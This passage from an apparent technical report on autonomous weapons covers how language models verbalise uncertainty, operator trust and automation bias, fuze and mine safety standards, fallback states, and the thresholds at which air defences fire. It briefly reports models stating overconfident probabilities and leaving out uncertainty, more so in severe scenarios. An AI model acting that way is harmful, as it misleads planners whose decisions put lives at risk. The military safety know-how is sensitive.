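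The models usually chose the same term when given the same input again. But they did not reliably choose stronger terms for higher values, and they did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. The subject, such as cancer or a restaurant recommendation, could also affect which term they chose. Some of the uncertainty levels would have been hard for anyone to tell apart using 100 samples, but the problem remained when the researchers supplied the summary figures directly. Most of the models were small, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. A lookup table will always turn 0.93 into "very likely", so a fixed scale does not need a language model.

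A planner who asks a language model about enemy intentions needs to know what the model's probability terms mean, but has no table that defines them. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 terms and compared the answers with human averages. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher values, so a reader may take a model's "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

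An earlier study, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), found that GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 terms and GPT-4 on 12. The two studies used different tests, so comparing them does not show how much models have improved.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Four smaller models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than the 25 points they would have averaged by always answering 50%. Three of the four are open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, a size that could appeal to a unit that must run its software offline. Another open model, with 26 billion parameters, was off by only 7.6 points.

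Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but sometimes caused strange errors. One model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had assessed how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Petridis and colleagues also cite work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they judged the statement it described to be true. This effect was much larger than in people. A model that summarises an analyst's report could therefore distort the analyst's meaning.

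### Whether the stated percentages are accurate

Even if a model and its readers agree that "likely" means 55 to 80%, the model's "likely" statements may come true much less often. Petridis and colleagues cite a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the confidence models state in words is less reliable than the probabilities they calculate internally for each piece of text, and more often too high. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which stated confidence averaged 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. Current models may do better, but a planner should not assume so without testing them.

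Models may also omit uncertainty altogether. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that models favour helpful, decisive answers over expressions of uncertainty. They also cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe, which is worrying for military use.

Training can make a model's wording match its internal confidence more closely. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches phrases to confidence levels using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions. It estimates the model's confidence in a claim by comparing the claim with the model's other answers. A model that made the same mistake in every answer would therefore appear confident and state the mistake firmly.

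There is even less evidence for finished intelligence reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed the research and found no study in which a language model fully met the standard for verified intelligence, which includes traceable sources, calibrated confidence and analyst review. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is studying how analysts use uncertainty statements from such models, and says it is still unclear how these statements affect analysts' trust.

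A planning staff could check a model as Friedman's team checked its forecasters, by recording every percentage it gives and scoring it once the outcome is known. This has worked for human analysts. Friedman and colleagues cite a study by Mandel and Barnes that found forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports surprisingly well calibrated. But for many planning questions the staff never learns the outcome, because the commander acts on the estimate. If a model puts the chance of an ambush on the northern road at 70% and the convoy takes the southern road, the staff may never learn whether there was an ambush.

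## Does showing confidence help operators decide?

An operator can correctly understand a confidence display such as "very likely (93%)" and still decide no better than without it. Experiments that test whether these displays are useful measure trust, reliance or joint accuracy, which are easy to confuse.

### Trust, reliance and joint accuracy

Trust is an attitude towards a system. It rests on a person's perception and experience of the system, according to *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's testers (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025). Reliance is the operator's behaviour, such as accepting the label "launcher" without checking it. Reliance is appropriate if the operator accepts labels that are probably right and checks or rejects those that are probably wrong. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that the operator gets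 right after seeing the machine's output.

*Why not both?* (2023) points out that studies of trust almost always measure reliance, which is how often people agree with the machine or switch to its answer. But a tired operator may distrust the example drone and still rely on its labels because there is no time to check them.

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give the example of the Patriot air-defence system. In 2003, errors in its automated identification and a habit of accepting its automated settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output despite evidence that it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.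 By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### Experiments with pilots and soldiers

Some of the best evidence for showing confidence comes from a flight simulator study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. Those who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

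These pilots could also judge from the aircraft itself, which went on handling badly if they responded wrongly. The drone's operator gets no such signal from a picture of a truck, and may not find out that a label was wrong until after an attack.

Combat identification aids for infantry are closer to the drone's task. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a flat battery. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) found that participants in a simulation were better at adjusting their readiness to shoot when they knew how reliable the aid was. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) extended this work to displays that show the aid's reliability during the task.

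Knowing about a weakness does not always help people correct for it. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested a query device and a system that shows the positions of friendly units. Participants did better with either aid than with none. But a ten-second delay in the position data sharply reduced the tracking system's benefit, whether or not participants knew about the delay. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, and an operator who knows its displayed position is out of date still does not know where it is now. Similarly, an operator who sees a confidence of 0.6 knows that the label may be wrong, but not what the vehicle is.

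### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing.

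People with a moderate background in AI switched most often after AI advice, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier images, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and AI background. Military training may explain the gap, but the comparison was not randomised,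 so it could not establish the cause.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. They counted 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and the AI agreed.

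Neither experiment tested a confidence score that changes from image to image. The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how well tested the adviser was said to be. Cadets who gave more weight to the "tested" adviser therefore could not expect to become more accurate by doing so. The experiments show that trained people respond to information about testing, but not that this response improves their decisions.

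### When the operator and the network make the same mistakes

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores for individual cases. Their 72 participants used an AI model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The display showed how many times out of ten the model was likely to be right. Participants followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, which the researchers took as a sign of better-calibrated trust. But the accuracy of participants and model together did not improve. The participants alone were right about 65% of the time and the model about 75%, and both tended to be wrong on the same cases.

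Suppose an operator and a network with these accuracies label the same 100 vehicles, so the network gets 25 wrong. If the operator's mistakes were unrelated to the network's, the operator would be right about 65% of those 25, or roughly 16. Perfect reliance, which means always choosing the right answer when either has it, would then raise accuracy from 75% to 91%. If the operator were right about only five of the 25, perfect reliance would raise accuracy only to 80%.

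Operators who rely on the network less when its confidence is low can lower joint accuracy. Suppose the network is right on 60% of blurred images and the operator is right on 50% of them. The display correctly shows 0.6, so the operator ignores the label and decides alone. To an observer, this reliance would look appropriate because it fell with confidence, but accuracy on those images would drop from 60% to 50%.

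In the drone example, a crane truck that the network labels as a launcher may look like one to the operator too. The operator can help mainly when they have information that the network lacks, such as a thermal image, a second angle or a map showing a building site nearby. A requirement for human review should therefore specify what extra information the reviewer receives. Testers should also measure the operator's accuracy on the vehicles that the network mislabels, because average accuracy over all vehicles is a poor measure of how many of the network's errors the review will catch.

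### What overconfidence does to an operator's checks

Suppose the operator checks only labels with a confidence below 0.9 and judges 90% of those correctly. Of 1,000 labels from the four drones, 92 are wrong. With a calibrated network, 200 labels fall below 0.9. An overconfident version gives the same labels but higher scores, which lifts 120 of those 200 above 0.9. The operator no longer checks those 120 labels, 30 of which are wrong.

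| | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the operator does not check | 800 | 920 |
| Errors among them | 32 | 62 |
| Labels the operator checks | 200 | 80 |
| Errors left after checking | 20 | 8 |
| Total errors left | 52 | 70 |
| Operator's time in use | 80% | 32% |

The operator removes 40 errors in the first case and only 22 in the second. The number of unexamined errors almost doubles, although the operator now has plenty of spare time and the screen shows fewer doubtful cases.

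The operator could use the spare time to check 120 of the high-confidence labels at random. About eight would be wrong, whereas an average displayed confidence of 0.97 would imply fewer than four. But an operator who is wrong 10% of the time would also dispute about 11 of the correct labels, which would obscure the difference. The displayed confidence should therefore be checked through in-service monitoring with confirmed identities, not by the operator alone.

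Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people seldom notice when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Their 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. They followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the calibrated group, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9. The underconfident AI raised accuracy by only 6.5 points, because people rejected correct advice more often.

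In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice case. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the AI's predictions less and rejected more correct ones, so their final accuracy did not improve significantly. A warning in the manual is a poor substitute for a calibrated network, although the participants were not soldiers, and operators who use the same system for months may learn to discount its scores.

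### What a requirement can say about the display

A requirement can specify whether the system shows confidence as a number, a band or a colour. A number preserves the most detail, and the "times out of ten" format used by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reminds readers that some of the system's labels will be wrong. Bands are quicker to read, but their boundaries should match the thresholds at which the operator must act differently. Traffic-light colours are risky because an operator could mistake a red mark for "low confidence" for an enemy marking. Standard NATO map symbols use red for hostile, green for neutral and yellow for unknown.

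Displays also differ in whether they describe the situation or recommend an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared the two in an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots, nine of whom had no aid. Accurate information of either kind helped. When the information was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, especially if the display recommended an action. A drone's display should therefore show "launcher, 0.93" but not recommend "engage".

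"Unknown" is more useful with a reason, because the operator's best response depends on it. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article on combining reports from several sensors, distinguishes four problems:

- The evidence about an object is imprecise, as with the launcher under its tarpaulin.
- The evidence may belong to a different object, as when two trucks drive close together.
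- Sources conflict, for example if the camera indicates a launcher and the radar a truck.
- The object may be of a type missing from the system's list, such as a towed howitzer.

Another picture may resolve the first reason for doubt, while the last needs a person who knows more types of vehicle than the network does. If the reason is mud on the lens, reviewing the picture is mostly a waste of time, and the operator should send another drone. The display should give only reasons that a monitor can detect, because a wrong reason would lead the operator to check the wrong thing.

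The operator can also judge the vehicle before seeing the network's label. This keeps the first judgement independent and leaves a record of how accurate the operator is without help. Such a record is useful because *As Confidence Aligns (2025)* found that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and that the effect could persist after they stopped using the AI.

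The drawback of recording a first answer is the time it takes. When the system defers 20% of cases, reviews already take up 80% of the operator's time. A first answer might add five seconds to each 20-second review, which would raise this to 100%. Asking for one in a random tenth of cases would raise it only to 82%, and would still show over time whether the operator's own judgement was getting worse.

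### The case against showing confidence

Some designers might prefer to hide confidence scores from a busy operator. A score is one more thing to read, and an operator under pressure may fall into accepting everything above 0.9. This habit is most dangerous in unfamiliar conditions, where the scores are least reliable. A good record makes the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Such designers would have the system use confidence internally to decide which cases to defer, and show the operator only a label or "unknown".

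But the network still needs to be calibrated if the score is hidden. If it is overconfident, a hidden threshold lets through the same 62 errors as in the example, and the operator has even less reason to suspect them. Hiding the score also makes a label at 0.91 look the same as one at 0.999. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had the demanding task of dealing with ice during a landing approach, and those who saw changing confidence did better than those who knew only the overall figure.

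A simple cue need not slow people down much either. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability (2003)*, twelve military police soldiers fired at live-fire targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision. An identification aid on the rifle did not meaningfully increase their reaction time. The aid's reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, but with only twelve soldiers, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

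Hiding confidence makes most sense when the drone is outside its operating envelope, as in the earlier report on vehicle 15. In tested conditions, a reasonable compromise is to show a band beside each label the operator has to review, with the exact score available on request. No experiment described here compared this arrangement with a hidden score at the drone operator's workload, so a programme would have to run its own. It would need about 680 independent decisions with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joint accuracy from 85% to 90%.

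## What is a safe state for a weapon?

When neither the system nor its operator can resolve a doubt, the system still has to do something. If it carries explosives, every option usually puts someone at risk. Treaties and engineering standards have addressed this problem for simpler weapons since 1907.

### Torpedoes and mines

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers naval weapons that keep running or drifting after their users lose control of them. Its first article, in the US State Department's published text, forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and unanchored ones within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". These rules resemble a lost-link rule, but they require the weapon to be disarmed, whereas the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 only limited which targets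 a weapon could attack.

The convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and effectively excludes modern mines that a ship can set off without touching them, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history. Even so, it has influenced customary law.

The *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires that no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines laid by other means outside marked and guarded areas. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no rates and requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

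If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can be allowed to fail in at most 1% of cases, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. A battery runs down even if the timer and electronics fail, so the mine still reaches this state. Few of a drone's fallbacks have this advantage. Flying home, for example, requires a working engine, fuel and navigation.

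The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on autonomous weapons from the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS), adopts the mechanisms but not the numbers. Under the draft, states should ensure that such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that an operator can deactivate only by radio might comply, even though a jammer could block the command.

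### Fuzes

A fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, starts in its safe state. It arms only after sensing physical conditions that normally occur together only during a launch, such as the acceleration and spin of an artillery shell. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a US Army presentation, explains that fuzes up to the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism and were prone to going off unintentionally. Designers in the Second World War began requiring two independent conditions for arming.

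The current US standard, MIL-STD-1316, allows a fuze to arm too early at most once in a million cases before launch, once in 10,000 before the munition leaves its launch tube and once in 1,000 before it has travelled a safe distance. Two independent locks make the strictest limit achievable, because if each fails once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million.

Under Redington's approach, analysts can assume that complicated software always fails and check whether the other locks are sufficient, rather than estimate how often the software will fail. With the two locks above, the calculation is 1 × 0.001 × 0.001, which still gives one in a million. A programme could treat a neural network the same way, assuming that it will send a detonation command at the worst moment and requiring locks that don't depend on it.

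This works only if the network can't operate the locks. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a rule requiring designers to isolate the safety features from the munition's other functions. Any component they cannot isolate counts as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard, which would be very hard for a neural network.

Fuzes protect the people who handle and launch a weapon, but they don't protect people it hits by mistake. In *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the US Department of Defense's fuze safety standard, the failure limits apply only until the munition is a safe distance away or "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection". If the example drone mistakenly fires a missile at a crane truck, the fuze will sense a normal launch and arm as intended.

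### Who bears the risk

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) calls a state safe if its risk is acceptable given what the system is doing and where. It gives the example of an armed weapon, which is unsafe during transport but safe when engaging a target, "except to the enemy". The definition doesn't specify who may be exposed to that risk, and different fallbacks expose different people.

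Suppose the example drone carries one small guided missile. The table compares this drone with an air-defence battery, a ground vehicle with a gun and an undersea vehicle with a torpedo, and lists the people or places most at risk from each fallback.

| Fallback | Armed drone | Air-defence battery | Armed ground vehicle | Undersea vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Aircrews the launcher may attack later | Defended site | Troops it escorts | Ships it guards |
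| Abort an attack | Civilians where the diverted missile lands | Defended site and people under debris | Troops relying on its fire | Ships in the torpedo's path |
| Loiter or wait | Civilians below, if fuel runs out | Battery's crew, if the enemy finds it | Troops stuck behind it | Passing ships |
| Return | Ground crew, if the missile is still armed | Defended site, once the battery leaves | People along the road | Recovery crew |
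| Ditch or abandon | Civilians below, then whoever finds the wreck | Whoever finds the missiles | Whoever finds the vehicle | Fishing crews and divers |
| Disarm | Troops who lose its support | Defended site | Troops it escorts | Ships it guards |
| Self-destruct | Civilians below | Civilians under the interceptor's debris | Anyone nearby | Nearby ships and divers |

A drone in flight can't just stop, because without power it will come down somewhere. If its engine fails at 1,000 metres and it glides ten metres for every metre it drops, it can reach any point within about ten kilometres. Before the flight, planners can choose empty ground within that distance of its route. Blowing up the drone over a town would keep the enemy from getting it but scatter debris on the people below.

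A ground vehicle can stop, and often should. But if it stops on a narrow road under fire, it traps the convoy behind it, so locking the gun and continuing to drive may be safer.

An undersea vehicle spends most of its time out of radio contact, so losing contact can't be the trigger for its fallback. It could surface after a fault, but then a ship might hit it or an enemy might tow it away. If it sinks to the seabed with a live torpedo, a fishing crew may haul it up years later.

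If the battery holds fire, it protects airliners but leaves the defended site exposed. Moving the battery away or disarming it has the same effect for longer, so if it develops a fault, no fallback is safe for the site unless another battery can take over.

Some fallbacks protect one group but endanger another. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) says a programme should address features that prevent the enemy from capturing and reusing a system. A self-destruct charge would serve that purpose, but it could also injure a farmer who finds the wreck. The guide adds that a vehicle returning from a contaminated area can contaminate the people who retrieve it.

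### Abort and recovery in existing weapons

Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving at a target, let the operator break off an attack at a late stage and choose another target. AeroVironment's Switchblade, for example, has a "wave-off" function for this. But the munition must still come down somewhere when its battery runs out.

Teledyne FLIR designed the Rogue 1 to be reusable. In Shephard's *SOF Week 2025* (2025), a company official says that the operator can disarm and recover it during or after flight, and that a visual indicator shows when a soldier can approach it safely. The indicator fits the 2021 guide's principle that an unmanned system counts as unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state.

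Disarming is complicated, partly because a fuze can be in more states than armed or disarmed. Janow lists nine in the revised standard, including "partially de-armed" and "sterilized". Engineers at the NAVSEA Warfare Centers, which work for the US Navy, present a fuze that can disarm after arming. It has nine actuators, and switches that show whether its locks are in place and where its slider is. This feedback matters because a fuze may fail to disarm when commanded to.

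The fuze also affects the safety of anyone who finds a crashed weapon. Northrop Grumman's *Electronic Fuzes Advance Modern Weapon Systems* claims that once the weapon's power is off, an electronic fuze is as safe as when it left the factory. This is a manufacturer's claim about a type of product it makes, and even if the fuze is safe, the explosive remains in the wreck.

The stored electricity may also take time to drain. *MIL-STD-1316E* allowed 30 minutes after the fuze failed or reached the end of its arming life. According to Janow, the revised standard replaced that limit with a time "as short as practical based on operational requirements". A programme should therefore set its own limit, taking into account that people may reach a crash in a town within a minute or two.

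Air-defence weapons raise the problem of what happens to shots that miss. Many interceptor missiles destroy themselves after a miss, and the land-based version of the Phalanx gun fires shells that explode in the air if they hit nothing. The falling fragments are still dangerous, but less so than an intact warhead.

### When should an air-defence battery fire?

Suppose a radar detects an object approaching a base, and the battery's recogniser gives a probability p that it is a threat. A wrong engagement costs C1, a missed threat costs C2, and firing always succeeds. The expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × C2. Firing is better when

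(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, so p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If C1 is 100 and C2 is 300, for example because a missile might hit a full barracks, the threshold is 100 / 400, or 0.25. If C2 is only 5, for example because a small surveillance drone might photograph an empty car park, the threshold is 100 / 105, or about 0.95. With p at 0.6, the battery should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. Chow's rule is similar but compares an error with the penalty for asking someone, and here nobody has time to ask.

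At a threshold of 0.25, the battery could fire at four objects that each had a probability just over 0.25, and it would be wrong about three of them on average. Firing may be the right choice if those three are decoys but not if they are airliners, so C1 can't be the same for every error.

As with the mix of launchers and trucks earlier, p depends on how common threats are. Suppose p is 0.92 for an object detected during an attack, when one object in ten is a missile. If the recogniser gives the same output in peacetime, when one object in 1,000 is a missile, p is only about 0.09. The battery should then hold fire even when a barracks is at stake, but it would fire if it still used its wartime figures after a ceasefire.

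Firing doesn't always succeed either. If the chance of a hit is the same for a missile and an airliner, the threshold stays the same, because the expected harm from firing at an airliner and the expected benefit of firing at a missile shrink in proportion. But if the battery would certainly hit an airliner and would stop only half of missiles, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 100 / (100 + 150), or 0.40.

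The most important omission is the option of waiting. If C2 is again 300 and p is 0.3, firing has an expected loss of 70 and holding fire 90. If another ten seconds of tracking would identify the object for certain but reduce the chance of stopping a real missile by 10 percentage points, waiting has an expected loss of only 0.3 × 0.1 × 300, or 9. The threshold should therefore apply only when no more useful evidence can arrive in time.

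Waiting may also be a legal duty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that a target is not. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer who fires at a probability of 0.3 when another radar sweep is available could break this duty, even though the formula that leaves out waiting favours firing. The law's limits on harming civilians also still apply when the expected benefits exceed the harms.

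### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe component stops working when it fails, in a way that reduces danger. For example, a fail-safe fuze can no longer detonate after it fails. A fail-operational component keeps working after a fault, usually because it has a spare, at least until the system reaches a safe state.

The armed drone needs both fail-safe and fail-operational components. Its missile and recogniser can be fail-safe, because after a fault the missile should stay locked and the recogniser should return "unknown". Its flight controls must be fail-operational, because they have to keep working after a fault to bring the drone down away from people.

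In air defence, it can be dangerous to treat not firing as a safe state. In February 1991, a timing error in a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia caused its radar to search the wrong place for an incoming Iraqi missile. The battery never fired, and the missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A fail-operational design would have needed a monitor to detect the error and another computer or battery to take over.

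Spare components help less when they share a weakness. Suppose a flight computer fails on one flight in 1,000. Two independent computers would both fail on one flight in a million. But if 5% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a faulty shared power supply, the drone loses both on about one flight in 20,000. Under the 2021 guide, designers should therefore minimise common-cause failures. A second copy of the same neural network protects against a broken processor but not against a wrong label, since both copies will label the crane truck "launcher".

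### Fallbacks for each phase of a mission

The 2007 guide calls for a system that unexpectedly loses its command link to enter a "pre-determined and expected state and mode". "Expected" matters because troops and other aircraft nearby need to know what the drone will do. But the best response changes during the mission, so designers need an ordered list for each phase:

| Phase | First choice | Second choice | Last resort |
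|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | Stay still with the missile locked | Cut the power | Keep people away |
| Flight to the target area | Return to base | Land at another recovery point | Ditch on empty ground |
| Search | Return "unknown" and look again | Leave the area and loiter | Return with the missile locked |
| Attack, before launch | Hold fire and climb away | Return with the missile locked | Ditch on empty ground |
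| Attack, after launch | Steer the missile to an empty spot | Disable the warhead in flight | None |
| Return | Land at base | Land at another recovery point | Ditch on empty ground |

The drone should take the first option that still works. A drone with mud on its lens can usually still fly home by satellite navigation. If a jammer also blocks that signal, the drone may need to land or ditch before it drifts over a town. The 2021 guide says operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, which makes the second option more useful.

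A list also needs a rule for moving back up. If the link cuts in and out every few seconds, the drone could alternate between attacking and going home. Designers could require the link to stay up for 30 seconds, and an operator to confirm, before the drone resumes an attack.

The guide recommends "deterministic checkpoints", at which a person or simple, testable software reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can intervene. The most important checkpoint is just before an irreversible step. In the 2021 guide, the design rule requires an abort function that brings the system to a safe state. However, a separate operating rule gives the operator the ability to abort only "if appropriate and feasible", and aborting may not be feasible after launch.

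The last moment to stop the drone's missile depends on three times:

time needed = link delay + operator's decision + time to steer clear

Suppose these take one, two and two seconds, or five in total. A missile launched from two kilometres away at 250 metres a second hits after eight seconds, so the operator must notice the problem within three seconds of launch, while the missile is still at least 1,250 metres from the target. From one kilometre away, the flight takes four seconds and the operator can't stop it. Even with enough time, the missile needs somewhere else to land, so the drone should not launch unless there is an empty spot within the missile's reach.

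### Does doubt always mean holding fire?

The law supports caution about some kinds of doubt. Amended Protocol II requires those using mines to presume, in case of doubt, that a house, school or place of worship is not contributing to military action. Additional Protocol I has a similar rule for attacks in general, and also requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. Neither protocol specifies how much doubt triggers these presumptions. The rules on buildings also assume that people know what kind of object they are looking at, whereas the drone has difficulty telling a crane truck from a launcher.

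A strict rule would forbid an attack whenever there is any doubt. The case for it is that a wrong attack can't be undone, while a missed target often appears again. Unlike C1, the rule also doesn't require commanders to put a value on civilian lives. Taken literally, though, it would forbid every attack, because no recogniser's probability is exactly 1. A usable version needs a threshold high enough that few civilians would be at risk, and evidence that the system meets it.

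The argument against the rule is that holding fire can also get people killed. In May 1987, the frigate USS *Stark* did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft in the Persian Gulf, and the aircraft's two missiles killed 37 sailors. The following year, also in the Gulf, the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A strict rule would have protected the airliner but not helped the *Stark*, whose crew failed to recognise the threat in time.

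The strict rule is convincing for a drone that is looking for launchers, because if it holds fire it can usually look again or send the picture to an analyst. An exception for launchers about to fire would be risky, despite its appeal, because it would apply when the drone had the least time to check.

The case for firing despite some doubt is stronger when a battery is defending a barracks, because there will be no second chance to intercept the missile. Designers can reduce the conflict between stopping missiles and sparing airliners by relying less on the neural network. An object that descends steeply at several times the speed of sound is almost certainly not an airliner, and a simple check of its speed and path can establish this without a learned classifier. The battery could fire automatically at objects that meet these criteria, and an operator could decide on the rest.

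Slow objects remain hard to identify, since an attack drone and a light aircraft can fly at the same speed and height. Closing the airspace around the base to civilian traffic would make mistakes less likely, though a lost pilot could still fly into it. Shelters would protect the troops and so reduce C2. This would raise the threshold for firing, which would also protect the pilot.

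## How can control be handed back to an operator in time?

An air-defence battery that leaves doubtful objects to its operator protects the site only if the operator can take over before the object arrives. The operator has to notice the alert, work out what is happening, decide, act, and wait for the action to take effect. To work out what is happening when the recogniser returns "unknown" for an approaching aircraft, the operator has to find the track on the screen, check its speed, height and transponder signal, and remember which friendly flights are due. If the operator then launches an interceptor, it still needs time to reach its target.

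In research on automated cars, the takeover time is the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action. The time budget is how long the driver has before the automation reaches its limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines the takeover buffer as the time budget minus the takeover time. If the buffer is negative, the automation stops before the driver is ready.

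### Why automation makes takeovers harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from process plants and flight decks to argue that automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job and the least practice at it. Designers automate what they can and expect the operator to step in when something goes wrong. But manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched the system for months may perform like a beginner when taking over. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

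Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

Telling operators to watch more closely does little good. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She also said that people cannot check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than they do. The crews in the 2003 Patriot shootings were in a similar position, supervising automation whose settings they had grown used to accepting.

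Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the loss of awareness in a navigation task partly automated by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. When the program failed, people with low awareness of the situation were slower to decide. How much control they had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss of awareness was the shift from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If so, a louder alarm cannot give operators the understanding they never built up, even if it gets their attention.

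A presentation by SA Technologies divides the problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding what state it is in. One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, the automation was doing what they had selected, and there was no failure to detect. A battery's operator could make a similar mistake by believing that the system needs approval before firing when it is actually in automatic mode.

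### How long drivers and drone operators take

The largest body of measurements comes from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, where individual times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

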